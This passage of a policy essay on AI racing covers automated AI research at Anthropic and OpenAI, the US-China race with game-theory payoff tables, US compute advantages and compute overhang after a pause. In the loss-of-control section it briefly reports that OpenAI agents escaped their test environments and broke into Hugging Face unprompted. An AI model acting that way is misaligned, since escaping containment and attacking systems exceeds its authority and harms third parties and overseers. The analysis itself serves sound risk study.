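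One company can't achieve much by slowing down alone. If only one adopts the common limit, the others reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, but it covers safety controls and audits and sets no limit on speed. Gan therefore expects the race to continue at the same pace.

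The exact percentages deserve little weight. Companies in the model care only about the situation at the end of the takeoff, so they lose nothing by turning customers away. A real company would think harder before doing so. The model also assumes that the race has an end.

### How much research AI did in 2026

According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Anthropic's October securities filing put Claude's share at over 90% in September. The company also estimates that AI completed 26% of its research and development work in August with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. It relied on its own models for that estimate.

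Neither percentage measures the speed of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into research and engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training. If AI writes code instantly but people still wait two weeks for an experiment to finish, the project takes almost as long as before.

Estimates differ widely on how much overall progress speeds up when staff work faster. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that staff would have to work about five times faster to double the pace of progress. Anthropic had suggested that doubling the pace would take a speed-up of about 40-fold, roughly ten times what it had observed. If the pace rises as a fixed power of labour speed, a fourfold speed-up makes progress about 1.8 times as fast on Redwood's guess and 1.3 times on Anthropic's.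 A company could therefore truthfully report that its staff were four times as productive while its models improved only slightly faster.

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks on the study, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and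 it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could accelerate other developers. AI also improves most easily on tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. A companion study, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but says those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

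OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, is also automating its research. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that AI agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 working days of effort for every human working day. Until June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than the human staff worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices. Even so, people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and people still set the research priorities. OpenAI says it now has the equivalent of a research intern and is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

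Forecasters disagree about whether the loop will take off and how soon it could. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate that by mid-2028 AI could complete research projects lasting several months. Tadepalli gives no date and only about even odds that the loop can sustain itself.

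These estimates are about different events, so they can't be compared directly. AI might complete long research projects in 2028 without setting off an explosion, if experiments or hard-to-automate tasks limit progress. But a developer deciding whether to race would act very differently on Mowshowitz's extrapolation than on Tadepalli's even odds.

### What would show a lead growing

The clearest evidence of a growing lead would be a second company taking longer to catch up with the leader at each new level of capability. An auditor could choose a series of increasingly hard tests and record when each company's best internal model first passed each one. If the second company passed three successive tests three, four and then six months after the leader, the lead would be growing. Release dates are a poor substitute, because companies can keep their best models private for months, as Anthropic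 did with Mythos.

One result in METR's study may hint at such a lead. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic may be pulling ahead, but METR notes that the index may instead have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Similar audits at OpenAI and Google would help settle the question.

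Auditors would also need to know why a company was speeding up. Chan and colleagues want developers to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI systems that do research. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion can happen, more than all the other inputs combined. If a leader's efficiency were improving faster than its rivals' without more compute per experiment, its advantage would come from the feedback loop and not just a bigger budget.

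The size of a lead depends on the pace of research as well as the length of the delay, since a three-month delay at twice the old pace amounts to six months of earlier progress. So far there is no public evidence of a growing lead, whether measured in calendar time or in research progress. Leads at the top have shortened since GPT-4, and even at twice the old pace, the eight days that Claude Fable 5.2 stayed ahead would equal only about 16 days of earlier progress.

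## The United States and China: the race to superintelligence

Some people expect AI to become superintelligent, meaning far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking, and they want the US government to race to get there before China. The first country to do so might gain a decisive strategic advantage, which Nick Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* as a lead large enough to dominate the whole world. That would be worth more than market share, and it is the extreme case of the lasting advantage $V$ in the spend-now-or-wait test.

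### The case for getting there first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the first-mover argument in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that a country with superintelligence would have billions of automated scientists and engineers that could do decades of military research in a few years.

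Aschenbrenner used the 1991 Gulf War to show how decisive a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology can be. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved very fast. He thought even nuclear weapons might not protect the losing side, because better sensors could find its submarines and tiny drones could disable its missiles.

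The argument also holds that a lead matters for safety, because a country two years ahead could stop for six months at a critical moment to make sure it controlled its systems, while a country two months ahead could not. Aschenbrenner doubted that a treaty could make such a pause possible, since either side could break it and win before the other caught up. He expected China to be a serious competitor once its leaders took AI seriously, because it could steal American algorithms and build power plants faster than the United States. In the previous decade, China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total.

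In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI with general human abilities.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei holds a more cautious version. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but he also called for slower development. The earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), proposes coordination among democracies and then, as far as possible, with China. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his two reasons for fearing a Chinese lead: Chinese projects would take risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and if they got away with it, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Amodei concludes that democracies can slow down only by as much as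 they are ahead.

Both writers therefore want a lead partly to allow time for safety. Whether that works depends on how a race affects how careful competitors are.

### How a race reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this. Each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Its score is $c - s$, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

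A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 in a disaster and $1-e$ if a rival's AI works, where $e$ stands for enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning is worth $se$ more to it than losing to a rival. But it would have won anyway in $1/n$ of cases, and in those it has added $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster. The gain and the cost balance at

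$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, the risk disappears.

Surprisingly, the teams are more dangerous when they know each other's capabilities. For the two bitter rivals, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. The leader then chooses a safety level of $\Delta/e$, where $\Delta$ is its lead in capability. At that level, the second team would rather lose than give up the safety needed to overtake. The leader therefore takes almost no precautions when it is barely ahead, but can take all of them if its lead is $e$ or more.

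The model therefore supports the claim that a large lead leaves room for safety precautions, and implies that a close race between hostile countries is about the worst way to build a dangerous technology. Chinese AI models have mostly trailed American ones by months, so the race is fairly close. But the model assumes that every team races, whereas governments can choose not to.

### When racing stops being the best choice

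A payoff table can include that choice. On the same scale, suppose each country values its own controlled win at 1, its rival's controlled win at 0.5, a loss of control by either country at 0, and a world in which neither builds superintelligence at 0.8. The winner loses control with probability $p$, and if both race, each is equally likely to win. The American payoff comes first in each cell.

| | China holds back | China races |
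|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | $0.8,\ 0.8$ | $0.5(1-p),\ 1-p$ |
| **United States races** | $1-p,\ 0.5(1-p)$ | $0.75(1-p),\ 0.75(1-p)$ |

If China holds back, the United States gets $1-p$ by racing and 0.8 by holding back too, so racing stops being its best selfish choice once $p$ is above 20%. More generally, the threshold is $1-h$, where $h$ is the value of a world in which both hold back.

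Below the threshold, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. At $p = 10\%$, each does better by racing, whatever the other does, but when both race they each get 0.675 instead of the 0.8 they would get if both held back. Above the threshold, they are in a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. The last column below shows how confident the United States would have to be that China will hold back for holding back to be its own better choice.

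| Chance of losing control | US payoff if China holds back: hold back / race | US payoff if China races: hold back / race | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.80 / 0.90 | 0.45 / 0.68 | No level is enough |
| 30% | 0.80 / 0.70 | 0.35 / 0.53 | 64% |
| 50% | 0.80 / 0.50 | 0.25 / 0.38 | 29% |
| 75% | 0.80 / 0.25 | 0.13 / 0.19 | 10% |

If China is certain to race, the United States does better by racing at every $p$ below 100%, because the disaster is just as likely either way. But if a second racer makes disaster more likely, staying out can be the better choice. For example, if China would lose control 10% of the time when racing alone, the United States would do better to stay out if joining pushed the risk above 40%. A government that thinks a Chinese victory is as bad as human extinction would still join at any risk short of certainty. People who agree about the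 danger of AI can therefore disagree about racing because they differ on how bad it would be to lose.

Nobody can measure $p$ for a system that doesn't exist yet, but there is some evidence against assuming it is close to zero. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to attack it. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, equally out of control, could take over the entire internet.

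### Why a bigger prize brings bigger dangers

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the size of the prize and the risk of disaster rise together, whereas the table treats them as separate. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this, then examine what else would follow.

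The race could lead to war. If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear weapons, a rival close to building it would threaten that country's survival. The threatened country would have reason to attack its rival's data centres or chip factories while it still could. Katzke and Futerman argue that a racing country could avoid such an attack in three ways, each of which undermines the case for racing. Its rivals might not understand what was at stake, but then they wouldn't be racing. It might keep the project secret, which is hard with enormous data centres. Or its rivals might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody had time for safety.

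The risk of losing control also grows. To be decisive, a superintelligence would have to beat every other advanced AI of its day as well as existing armies. That would require a very fast jump in capability, which leaves the least time to develop ways of controlling the system. An advocate of racing therefore can't assume an explosive takeoff when estimating the prize and then assume gradual progress when estimating $p$.

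A country might overcome both dangers and still lose the system of government it was defending. The few people in charge of a superintelligence would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own courts, legislature and voters as over foreign armies.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China are in a trust dilemma. Their payoff table gives each side 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. The other two entries seem to be reversed, because read in the usual order they make cooperation the best choice whatever the rival does, which contradicts the text. Once they are swapped, a country should hold back if it is more than 11% confident that its rival will too. That figure is so low because Katzke and Futerman assume mutual restraint is ten times as good as a mutual race.

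One of the paper's own examples shows how a government could reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise. If it considers both outcomes equally disastrous, it will accept the 10% risk and build superintelligence. The argument for restraint holds only if the chance of losing control is higher, or if the chance that China will build it can be reduced, for example by an agreement that each side can check.

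Katzke and Futerman thought governments could verify such an agreement because a superintelligence project would look different from civilian AI. That is harder to believe in 2026, when leading companies use the same models and chips to do research and serve paying customers. Satellite images can show where a large data centre is, but not what its chips are doing.

Their prediction of war is also uncertain. They cite a war game about AI competition in which countries that were falling behind regularly turned to military force. Some historical evidence points the other way. Mateusz, a researcher at the think tank Convergence Analysis, notes in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* that the United States did not attack Moscow in the 1950s or Pyongyang in the early 2000s to stop them building up nuclear arsenals. Governments seem more reluctant to start a preventive war than a simple model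 of rational states implies, though a covert attack would be a smaller step than war.

### Sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes keeping the peace through the threat of covert attack. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any country that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, so if the threat is credible, no country gains by trying.

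Mateusz doubts that sabotage would be so easy. The usual precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. It took years to prepare, and its makers needed detailed intelligence about the people, equipment and routines at the site. China has more and better-trained technical staff than Iran had, and a country in a race for superintelligence would guard its project closely.

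AI has since become much better at the coding part, as Mythos showed in the British tests. Gathering intelligence about a secret facility is a different task, and success on a simulated network is weak evidence that AI can do it.

Even so, sabotage can undermine the case for racing without destroying a project. The American lead in models is several months, so an attack that delays the leading American project by six months could erase that lead. A country that wants to be first also has to protect its lead, and security takes time that a country in a race is reluctant to spend.

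### What the winner would do with a lead

Both countries are clearly trying to build AI fast, but that doesn't show that either is right to hurry. Katja Grace, who writes the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, compares this to champions playing chess in a place where all the prizes are for checkers, so even the winner gets nothing. Grace also suggests thinking of AI as a Trojan horse. Several cities are racing to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, and nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers.

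In the payoff table, both countries could race at either $p = 10\%$ or $p = 30\%$. An outsider who sees them race can't tell whether each would race regardless or would stop if it trusted the other. Grace's comparison doesn't settle this, and someone who thinks the horse is probably full of treasure can accept the comparison and still want to race. But the comparison is a good answer to anyone who rejects negotiation just because the other side is already moving fast.

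Mateusz identifies several claims in the case for racing that its advocates rarely separate: that an AI could give a superpower a decisive advantage, that it would be good for the United States to have one, that the United States could build it soon enough to justify the investment, and that racing would still be the best plan after other countries reacted. Someone could accept the first two claims and still reject racing.

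Mateusz most doubts that the United States could build such an AI soon. Being much stronger than an opponent is often not enough, as the United States found in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. Better weapons were enough in Aschenbrenner's example, the 1991 Gulf War, because the coalition's aim was to drive an army out of Kuwait. World domination, as Bostrom uses the term, is closer to deciding how other countries are governed, and far stronger powers have repeatedly failed at that. Robot police and constant surveillance, which Aschenbrenner fears from a dictator, might make it easier, but a democracy that used them abroad would give up much of what it had raced to protect.

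If the lead were large but not decisive, the winner would have to use it before its rival caught up. Mateusz complains that advocates seldom say how. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is a partial exception. It proposes that a coalition of democracies combine military superiority with an offer to share the benefits of AI, until its adversaries prefer to accept the offer. With Chinese models only months behind, the coalition might not have long to persuade them. If it failed, the two sides could end up in a stand-off like the Cold War, but with more dangerous weapons.

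Bauschard adds that a better model doesn't produce drones by itself. A country also needs minerals, factories, electricity, engineers and trained military units, and China is strong in several of these. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capability is at stake, how large the gap would be and whether it would last beyond the next model release.

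### No finishing line

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, published by the website Lawfare, the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) say they think the metaphor of a race is wrong. They point out that the White House's AI plan compares the contest to the space race, which had a clear end when astronauts planted a flag on the Moon, whereas AI competition has none. In their view, a country could make a military lead permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research or threatening it into submission, and politicians who favour this should say so openly.

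They also argue that the leader helps its pursuers. Google published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built some of its small models on Meta's Llama, and Meta reportedly set up war rooms to work out DeepSeek's methods. Anthropic alleges that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its models through more than 16 million exchanges. In a serious race between governments, spies would add to these leaks.

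Leaks considerably weaken the treasure argument, but not for every technology. Arbel and Tokson note that leaders have stayed ahead for decades in stealth aircraft and in the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. These leads depend on factories, capital and practical skills that nobody can download.

They are less convincing about AI that improves itself. They expect diminishing returns and limits on hardware and electricity, and say competitors would soon catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. Competitors might catch up quickly, but AI that speeds up AI research could open a very large gap in capability before they did, which would worry a country that feared a decisive attack.

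Racing can also create the threat it is meant to counter. In a security dilemma, each country arms itself for defence, the other sees this as preparation for attack, and both become less safe. In early 2025 Mateusz found little evidence that China's leaders were trying to build AI for world domination. They seemed more interested in particular applications, though an American crash programme could change that.

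### Nine times the compute

The United States' lead in AI compute may be a better advantage than its lead in models if rivals can pick up its knowledge but not its factories. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Forethought, 29 October 2026) estimates that the country has about nine times as much AI compute as China. It concludes that the United States can slow its frontier research without losing its overall lead, because its lead in compute is worth years and its lead in research only a few months.

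Other estimates are similar. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives the United States 77% of the world's AI compute and China 12%, a ratio of 6.4. Dan Wang puts the ratio at roughly seven in *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, November 2026), and Scott Alexander puts it at ten in his Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*.

The US advantage is larger still in the compute available for using AI. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute, China has one, and each spends half a unit on research. The United States then has 8.5 units left for using AI, 17 times China's half unit. The table repeats Parrack's calculation with the other estimates.

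| Source | US compute as a multiple of China's | Compute left for other uses, as a multiple of China's |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | 6.4 | 12 |
| Freedom Frequency | 7 | 13 |
| Parrack | 9 | 17 |
| Astral Codex Ten | 10 | 19 |

These figures assume that one American research effort matches the whole Chinese one. If three American companies each matched it, Parrack's 17 would fall to 15, so the conclusion doesn't depend on that assumption.

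Research speed depends on how much compute a single company has. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. Gan's assumption that research speed rises with the square root of compute gives almost the same figure, since $\sqrt{3.5}$ is about 1.87. By that rule, the American company could match its rival's pace with 29% of its research compute. If it used twice as much as its rival, it would still be 1.4 times as fast and would free 43% of its research compute for safety or anything else.

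Alexander reaches a similar view about ordinary safety rules in Astral Codex Ten. He thinks safety advocates' concrete demands would affect the race by perhaps 1% or 2%, which is tiny compared with a tenfold advantage.

The estimate changes the treasure argument because only one country can use a given chip at a time, while several can usually use copies of the same trained model. China can copy a method or steal a model, but it can't copy the data centres needed to run millions of AI workers. A country with most of the chips can benefit from them without using them first. It can let someone else discover what works, then do it faster and on a larger scale. A lasting lead in compute may therefore be worth more than being the first to spend it, though the United States has to keep buying new chips to maintain that lead.

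Parrack goes further and suggests that nine times as many AI workers could put several defenders against every Chinese attacker, which works if the models are about equally good. In the British and American tests on Chrome, Kimi K3 never took full control of the program, though stronger models often did. Nine copies of a model that can't do a job may do no better than one, so the United States can't let its models fall too far behind, even if it can run more of them.

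### How the compute advantage could fail

Parrack considers three objections. The first is that China might pool its compute while the United States can't. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that China will build clusters of 100,000 chips or more so that at least one of its laboratories can come close to American ones. This could remove much of the American advantage in research speed. A single project with all of China's compute would have as much as an American company with a ninth of America's. By RAND's figures, China has 12% of the world's compute, while Epoch AI's estimate implies that the five best-resourced developers have less than 10% each on average.

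But a fully pooled Chinese project would leave nothing for the rest of the country's AI. It would also have to make different kinds of chips in distant places work together, and xAI reportedly had trouble doing that even with three sites in one region. Pooling could give China one competitive laboratory, but it wouldn't change the nine-to-one ratio between the countries.

Export controls are a more serious weakness. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China anyway. That is as much power as five sites the size of Colossus 1. In November the Commerce Department also restricted China's remote use of advanced chips in other countries, a rule Kurland and colleagues discuss in *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (2026). Rhodium Group's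 *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes American policy as caught between stricter enforcement and a more transactional approach to China.

China also makes its own chips, but they can't yet replace foreign ones. The AI Futures Project explains in *Why America Wins* that China's main chipmaker, SMIC, gets fewer working chips from its process, and that those chips perform worse. The group expects SMIC to be still catching up in 2027 and 2028, partly because only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Mateusz relayed a prediction that China's compute might equal America's by late 2026, but on the estimates above it is far behind. If China's compute doubled every year, though, it would reach today's American level in a little over three years, so a slowdown that relied on America's compute advantage would need frequent review.

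The last objection is that the United States might slow down too much and fall behind by accident. Compute would help it recover. If an American company fell six months behind and then returned to full speed, at 1.9 times its rival's pace, it would catch up in just under seven months.

That calculation assumes both sides have equally capable models for research. If China automated its research first and became ten times faster, an advantage of 1.9 times would not be enough until the United States had automated its own. The United States could then retake the lead, provided China had not done anything irreversible in the meantime. So the compute advantage makes it safe to be somewhat behind in most circumstances, but not in the one that worries Aschenbrenner most.

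An American slowdown would probably slow China as well. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, note that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less valuable secrets to steal. The United States therefore loses less by waiting if China depends heavily on copying. Parrack adds that a slower pace would give American companies time to improve their security, and that without better security a rival could take much or all of their lead overnight.

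If China's leaders expect the United States to turn its compute lead into lasting dominance, they may act while they still can. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that China might move against Taiwan if it thought American companies were close to building AI with general human abilities. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips on which the American advantage depends.

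## Pauses: whether unused compute rewards the first to restart

A government that slows AI development has to consider what happens when the slowdown ends. If developers stop training larger models while factories keep making chips, the gap between the largest possible training run and the largest actual one keeps growing. As this compute overhang grows, so does the temptation to restart first or to cheat. Opponents of a pause have made this argument since 2023, and some have concluded that developers should train as fast as they can so that no overhang builds up.

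The size of the overhang depends mostly on whether anyone keeps buying chips. If budgets are fixed and chips become 1.3 times as cost-effective each year, the largest affordable run grows 3.7-fold during a five-year pause. If developers keep buying chips and the compute available for a single run still grows fivefold a year, the largest run grows about 3,000-fold. With the constants from *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, the smaller increase removes 18% of the avoidable loss and the larger one removes 71%.

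### The 2023 debate

In February 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay on how the company hoped to build AI with general human abilities. Altman thought it was safer to build it early, partly because there would be less of a compute overhang, so later progress would be slower. A month later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter whose signatories asked every laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer stopped. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched xAI the same year.

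The overhang was a poor reason to reject that letter. At fivefold growth a year, available training compute would grow 2.2-fold during a six-month pause, enough to lower the loss by 4% under the 2020 scaling law. By comparison, GPT-4 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3.

The argument has more force against a pause of several years. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made the argument in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (September 2023). Belrose thought that any pause governments were likely to adopt would not restrict chip development, so AI would advance suddenly when the pause ended. Belrose also thought safety researchers learn mainly by working with new models and would miss that experience during a pause.

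Scott Alexander reviewed the dispute the following month in *Pause for Thought*. He distinguished a simple pause, which starts now and lasts for a fixed time, from a "surgical" pause, which developers save until AI can help with safety research and is about to become dangerous. Delaying the pause makes the time more useful but doesn't remove the overhang, and may even make the overhang more dangerous, because AI that can do research could use spare chips immediately.

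### Jumping back or resuming

Most of this debate assumed that a developer could quickly turn stored-up compute into capability. Zach Stein-Perlman questioned that in the AI Impacts post *Cruxes for overhang*, which describes two simplified models of what happens after a pause. In one, a developer that restarts jumps to the capability it would have had without the pause. In the other, progress resumes at the old rate, so a two-year pause leaves the developer permanently two years behind where it would have been. Stein-Perlman thinks the truth is somewhere in between.

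A single number can describe the range. If $\theta$ is the share of the lost progress that a developer recovers, a pause of length $T$ leaves it

$$(1-\theta)\,T$$

behind the old curve. Jumping all the way back means $\theta = 1$, and resuming at the old rate means $\theta = 0$. With $\theta = 0.5$, a developer that pauses for two years ends up one year behind, after making a year's worth of progress in a rush.

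The same number determines what a company loses by pausing alone. Suppose a company is three months ahead and stops for six months while its rival carries on. After the pause, it soon regains its three-month lead if $\theta = 1$, but is three months behind if $\theta = 0$. So a large overhang, which opponents count as a danger of pausing, would mean that a company pausing alone lost little. An executive can't consistently claim both that a pause would create a huge overhang and that the company would permanently lose its place.

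Suppose everyone stops for two years and one company secretly restarts a month before the rest. If $\theta = 0$, it gains a month of ordinary progress. If $\theta = 1$, it gains about two years' worth and keeps that lead until the others restart and make the same jump. As with automated research, the capability gap becomes much larger but the delay stays at one month, so the company benefits from cheating if it can use that month to do something its rivals can't undo.

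To tell the two models apart, Stein-Perlman asks how much weaker than GPT-4 a model would have been if someone had trained it in 2018 with the same amount of compute. Nobody can run that experiment now, but a rough calculation is possible. If better methods triple effective compute every year, GPT-4's $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, used with the methods of 2018, would have been worth

$$\frac{2.1 \times 10^{25}}{3^2} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

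with the methods of 2020. That is about 7.5 times GPT-3's compute. Such a model would probably have beaten GPT-3 two years before GPT-3 existed. But measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, it would have been only about a quarter of the way from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

The estimate could be off in either direction. The Transformer design already existed in 2018, and if many of the later gains came from using it at larger scale, the 2018 model would have been better than estimated. But its developers wouldn't have known how to divide the compute between model size and training data, and would probably have trained too large a model on too little data, a mistake that Chinchilla later identified.

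A pause that stops only large training runs therefore leaves more to gain from restarting than one that also stops research on methods. Even if that research continues, methods might improve more slowly than usual. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* treats algorithmic progress as partly a product of spending on compute. It combines this assumption with the steady trends of 2019 to 2025 to derive that the length of task AI can complete grows in proportion to the growth of compute. Slower compute growth would then slow the improvement in methods too. However, the model rules out an explosion driven by software alone, which many people who want a pause fear.

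Stein-Perlman lists several ways in which AI progress leads to more progress. Better models bring in revenue, investment, talented staff and data, and they help with research. A developer that has paused misses all of these benefits, so jumping all the way back is less realistic than in the simple model.

Stein-Perlman doubted that a good historical analogue existed, but the largest training runs after GPT-4 are a weak one. For almost two years, no run that Epoch AI could estimate reached five times GPT-4's compute. Then xAI trained Grok 3 with 22 times GPT-4's compute, almost exactly the increase that fivefold annual growth would have produced over those 23 months. But xAI's lead lasted only about five weeks. Nobody had imposed a pause, and everyone's methods had kept improving, so this is little evidence of what would happen after a real ban. It does suggest that the first company to use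 up an overhang may gain very little over rivals that have been working on methods.

### Heninger's search for earlier overhangs

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger looked for examples of overhang outside AI and found none. Heninger went through several hundred graphs of technological progress. They came from a database of 135 technologies, most with figures for cost and production over time, and from 21 case studies of possible sudden jumps. To count as an example, a technology had to show a clear trend, then a pause, then unusually fast growth back to the trend. The pause also had to have an outside cause, such as a war or a law, and the catch-up had to come from inputs that had improved in the meantime, as chips would during an AI pause.

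The closest match was the land speed record. It rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. No one set a new record until 1947, and there was little further progress until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could hardly get them until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, which then rose very fast for two years, but it didn't quite reach the old trend, and progress soon stopped again.

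Heninger points out that record-breaking cars have little economic or military value, so few people were trying to set the record. If it had mattered more, someone might have put a jet engine in a car earlier. It's unclear whether the higher stakes in AI make a sudden jump after a pause more or less likely. Companies that expect enormous profits would restart as soon as the law allowed, which makes a jump more likely. But they would also exploit every gap in the rules during the pause, which would use up some of the overhang early.

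Other cases looked similar but had different causes. Optical cable capacity stalled and then quickly returned to its trend because the next generation needed three technical changes at once instead of the usual one. Particle accelerators improved in bursts as physicists exhausted one design and moved to another. Alcohol is a better test of a ban, since the United States prohibited it from 1920 to 1933 while industrial methods improved. Heninger couldn't find comparable prices, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly got much cheaper.

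Nuclear power shows how unusual the overhang argument is. Its advocates say that looser regulation could cut construction costs by 90%, to their 1960s level. Nobody expects reactors to become about a million times cheaper, as they would if the 1960s trend were extended to the present.

Heninger suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban suddenly and completely. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences halted experiments with recombinant DNA, and strict guidelines replaced the ban the following year. The rules are still tighter than they were before 1974. A ban also drives away investors and talented people, who may not return. And if AI companies buy fewer chips, chipmakers have less reason to improve them, so the hardware that was supposed to keep improving during the pause improves more slowly too.

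These are good reasons to doubt that a long, general ban on AI would end in a burst of rapid progress. They are weaker for a limit on training that leaves companies free to serve customers, because those companies would keep buying chips. They are weaker still for cheating, because a cheater wouldn't wait for the ban to be repealed. The databases also contain few technologies that were banned and then fully permitted again, so finding no overhang among them is less informative than several hundred graphs might suggest. Heninger concludes that an overhang is plausible enough to worry about but shouldn't be treated as the default.

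### Racing to avoid an overhang

The opposite policy is to use chips as fast as factories make them, as Altman's essay implied. Its supporters hope that the smartest AI will then always need a large share of the world's hardware, so no single discovery can suddenly produce thousands of very capable copies. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* responds to this argument. It is part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence.

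MIRI thinks racing would be suicidal, because researchers are nowhere near knowing how to build AI that reliably pursues the goals its designers intend. An AI that needs a large share of the world's hardware might also discover algorithms or chip designs that let thousands of AIs run on the same hardware. Much greater efficiency seems possible, since a data centre can use as much electricity as a small city, while a human body runs on about 100 watts.

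Racing also creates an overhang in the older sense of spare hardware for running AI. If GPT-4 took 10,000 chips to train and eight to run each copy, the training cluster could run 1,250 copies on the day training ended. Larger clusters increase this overhang.

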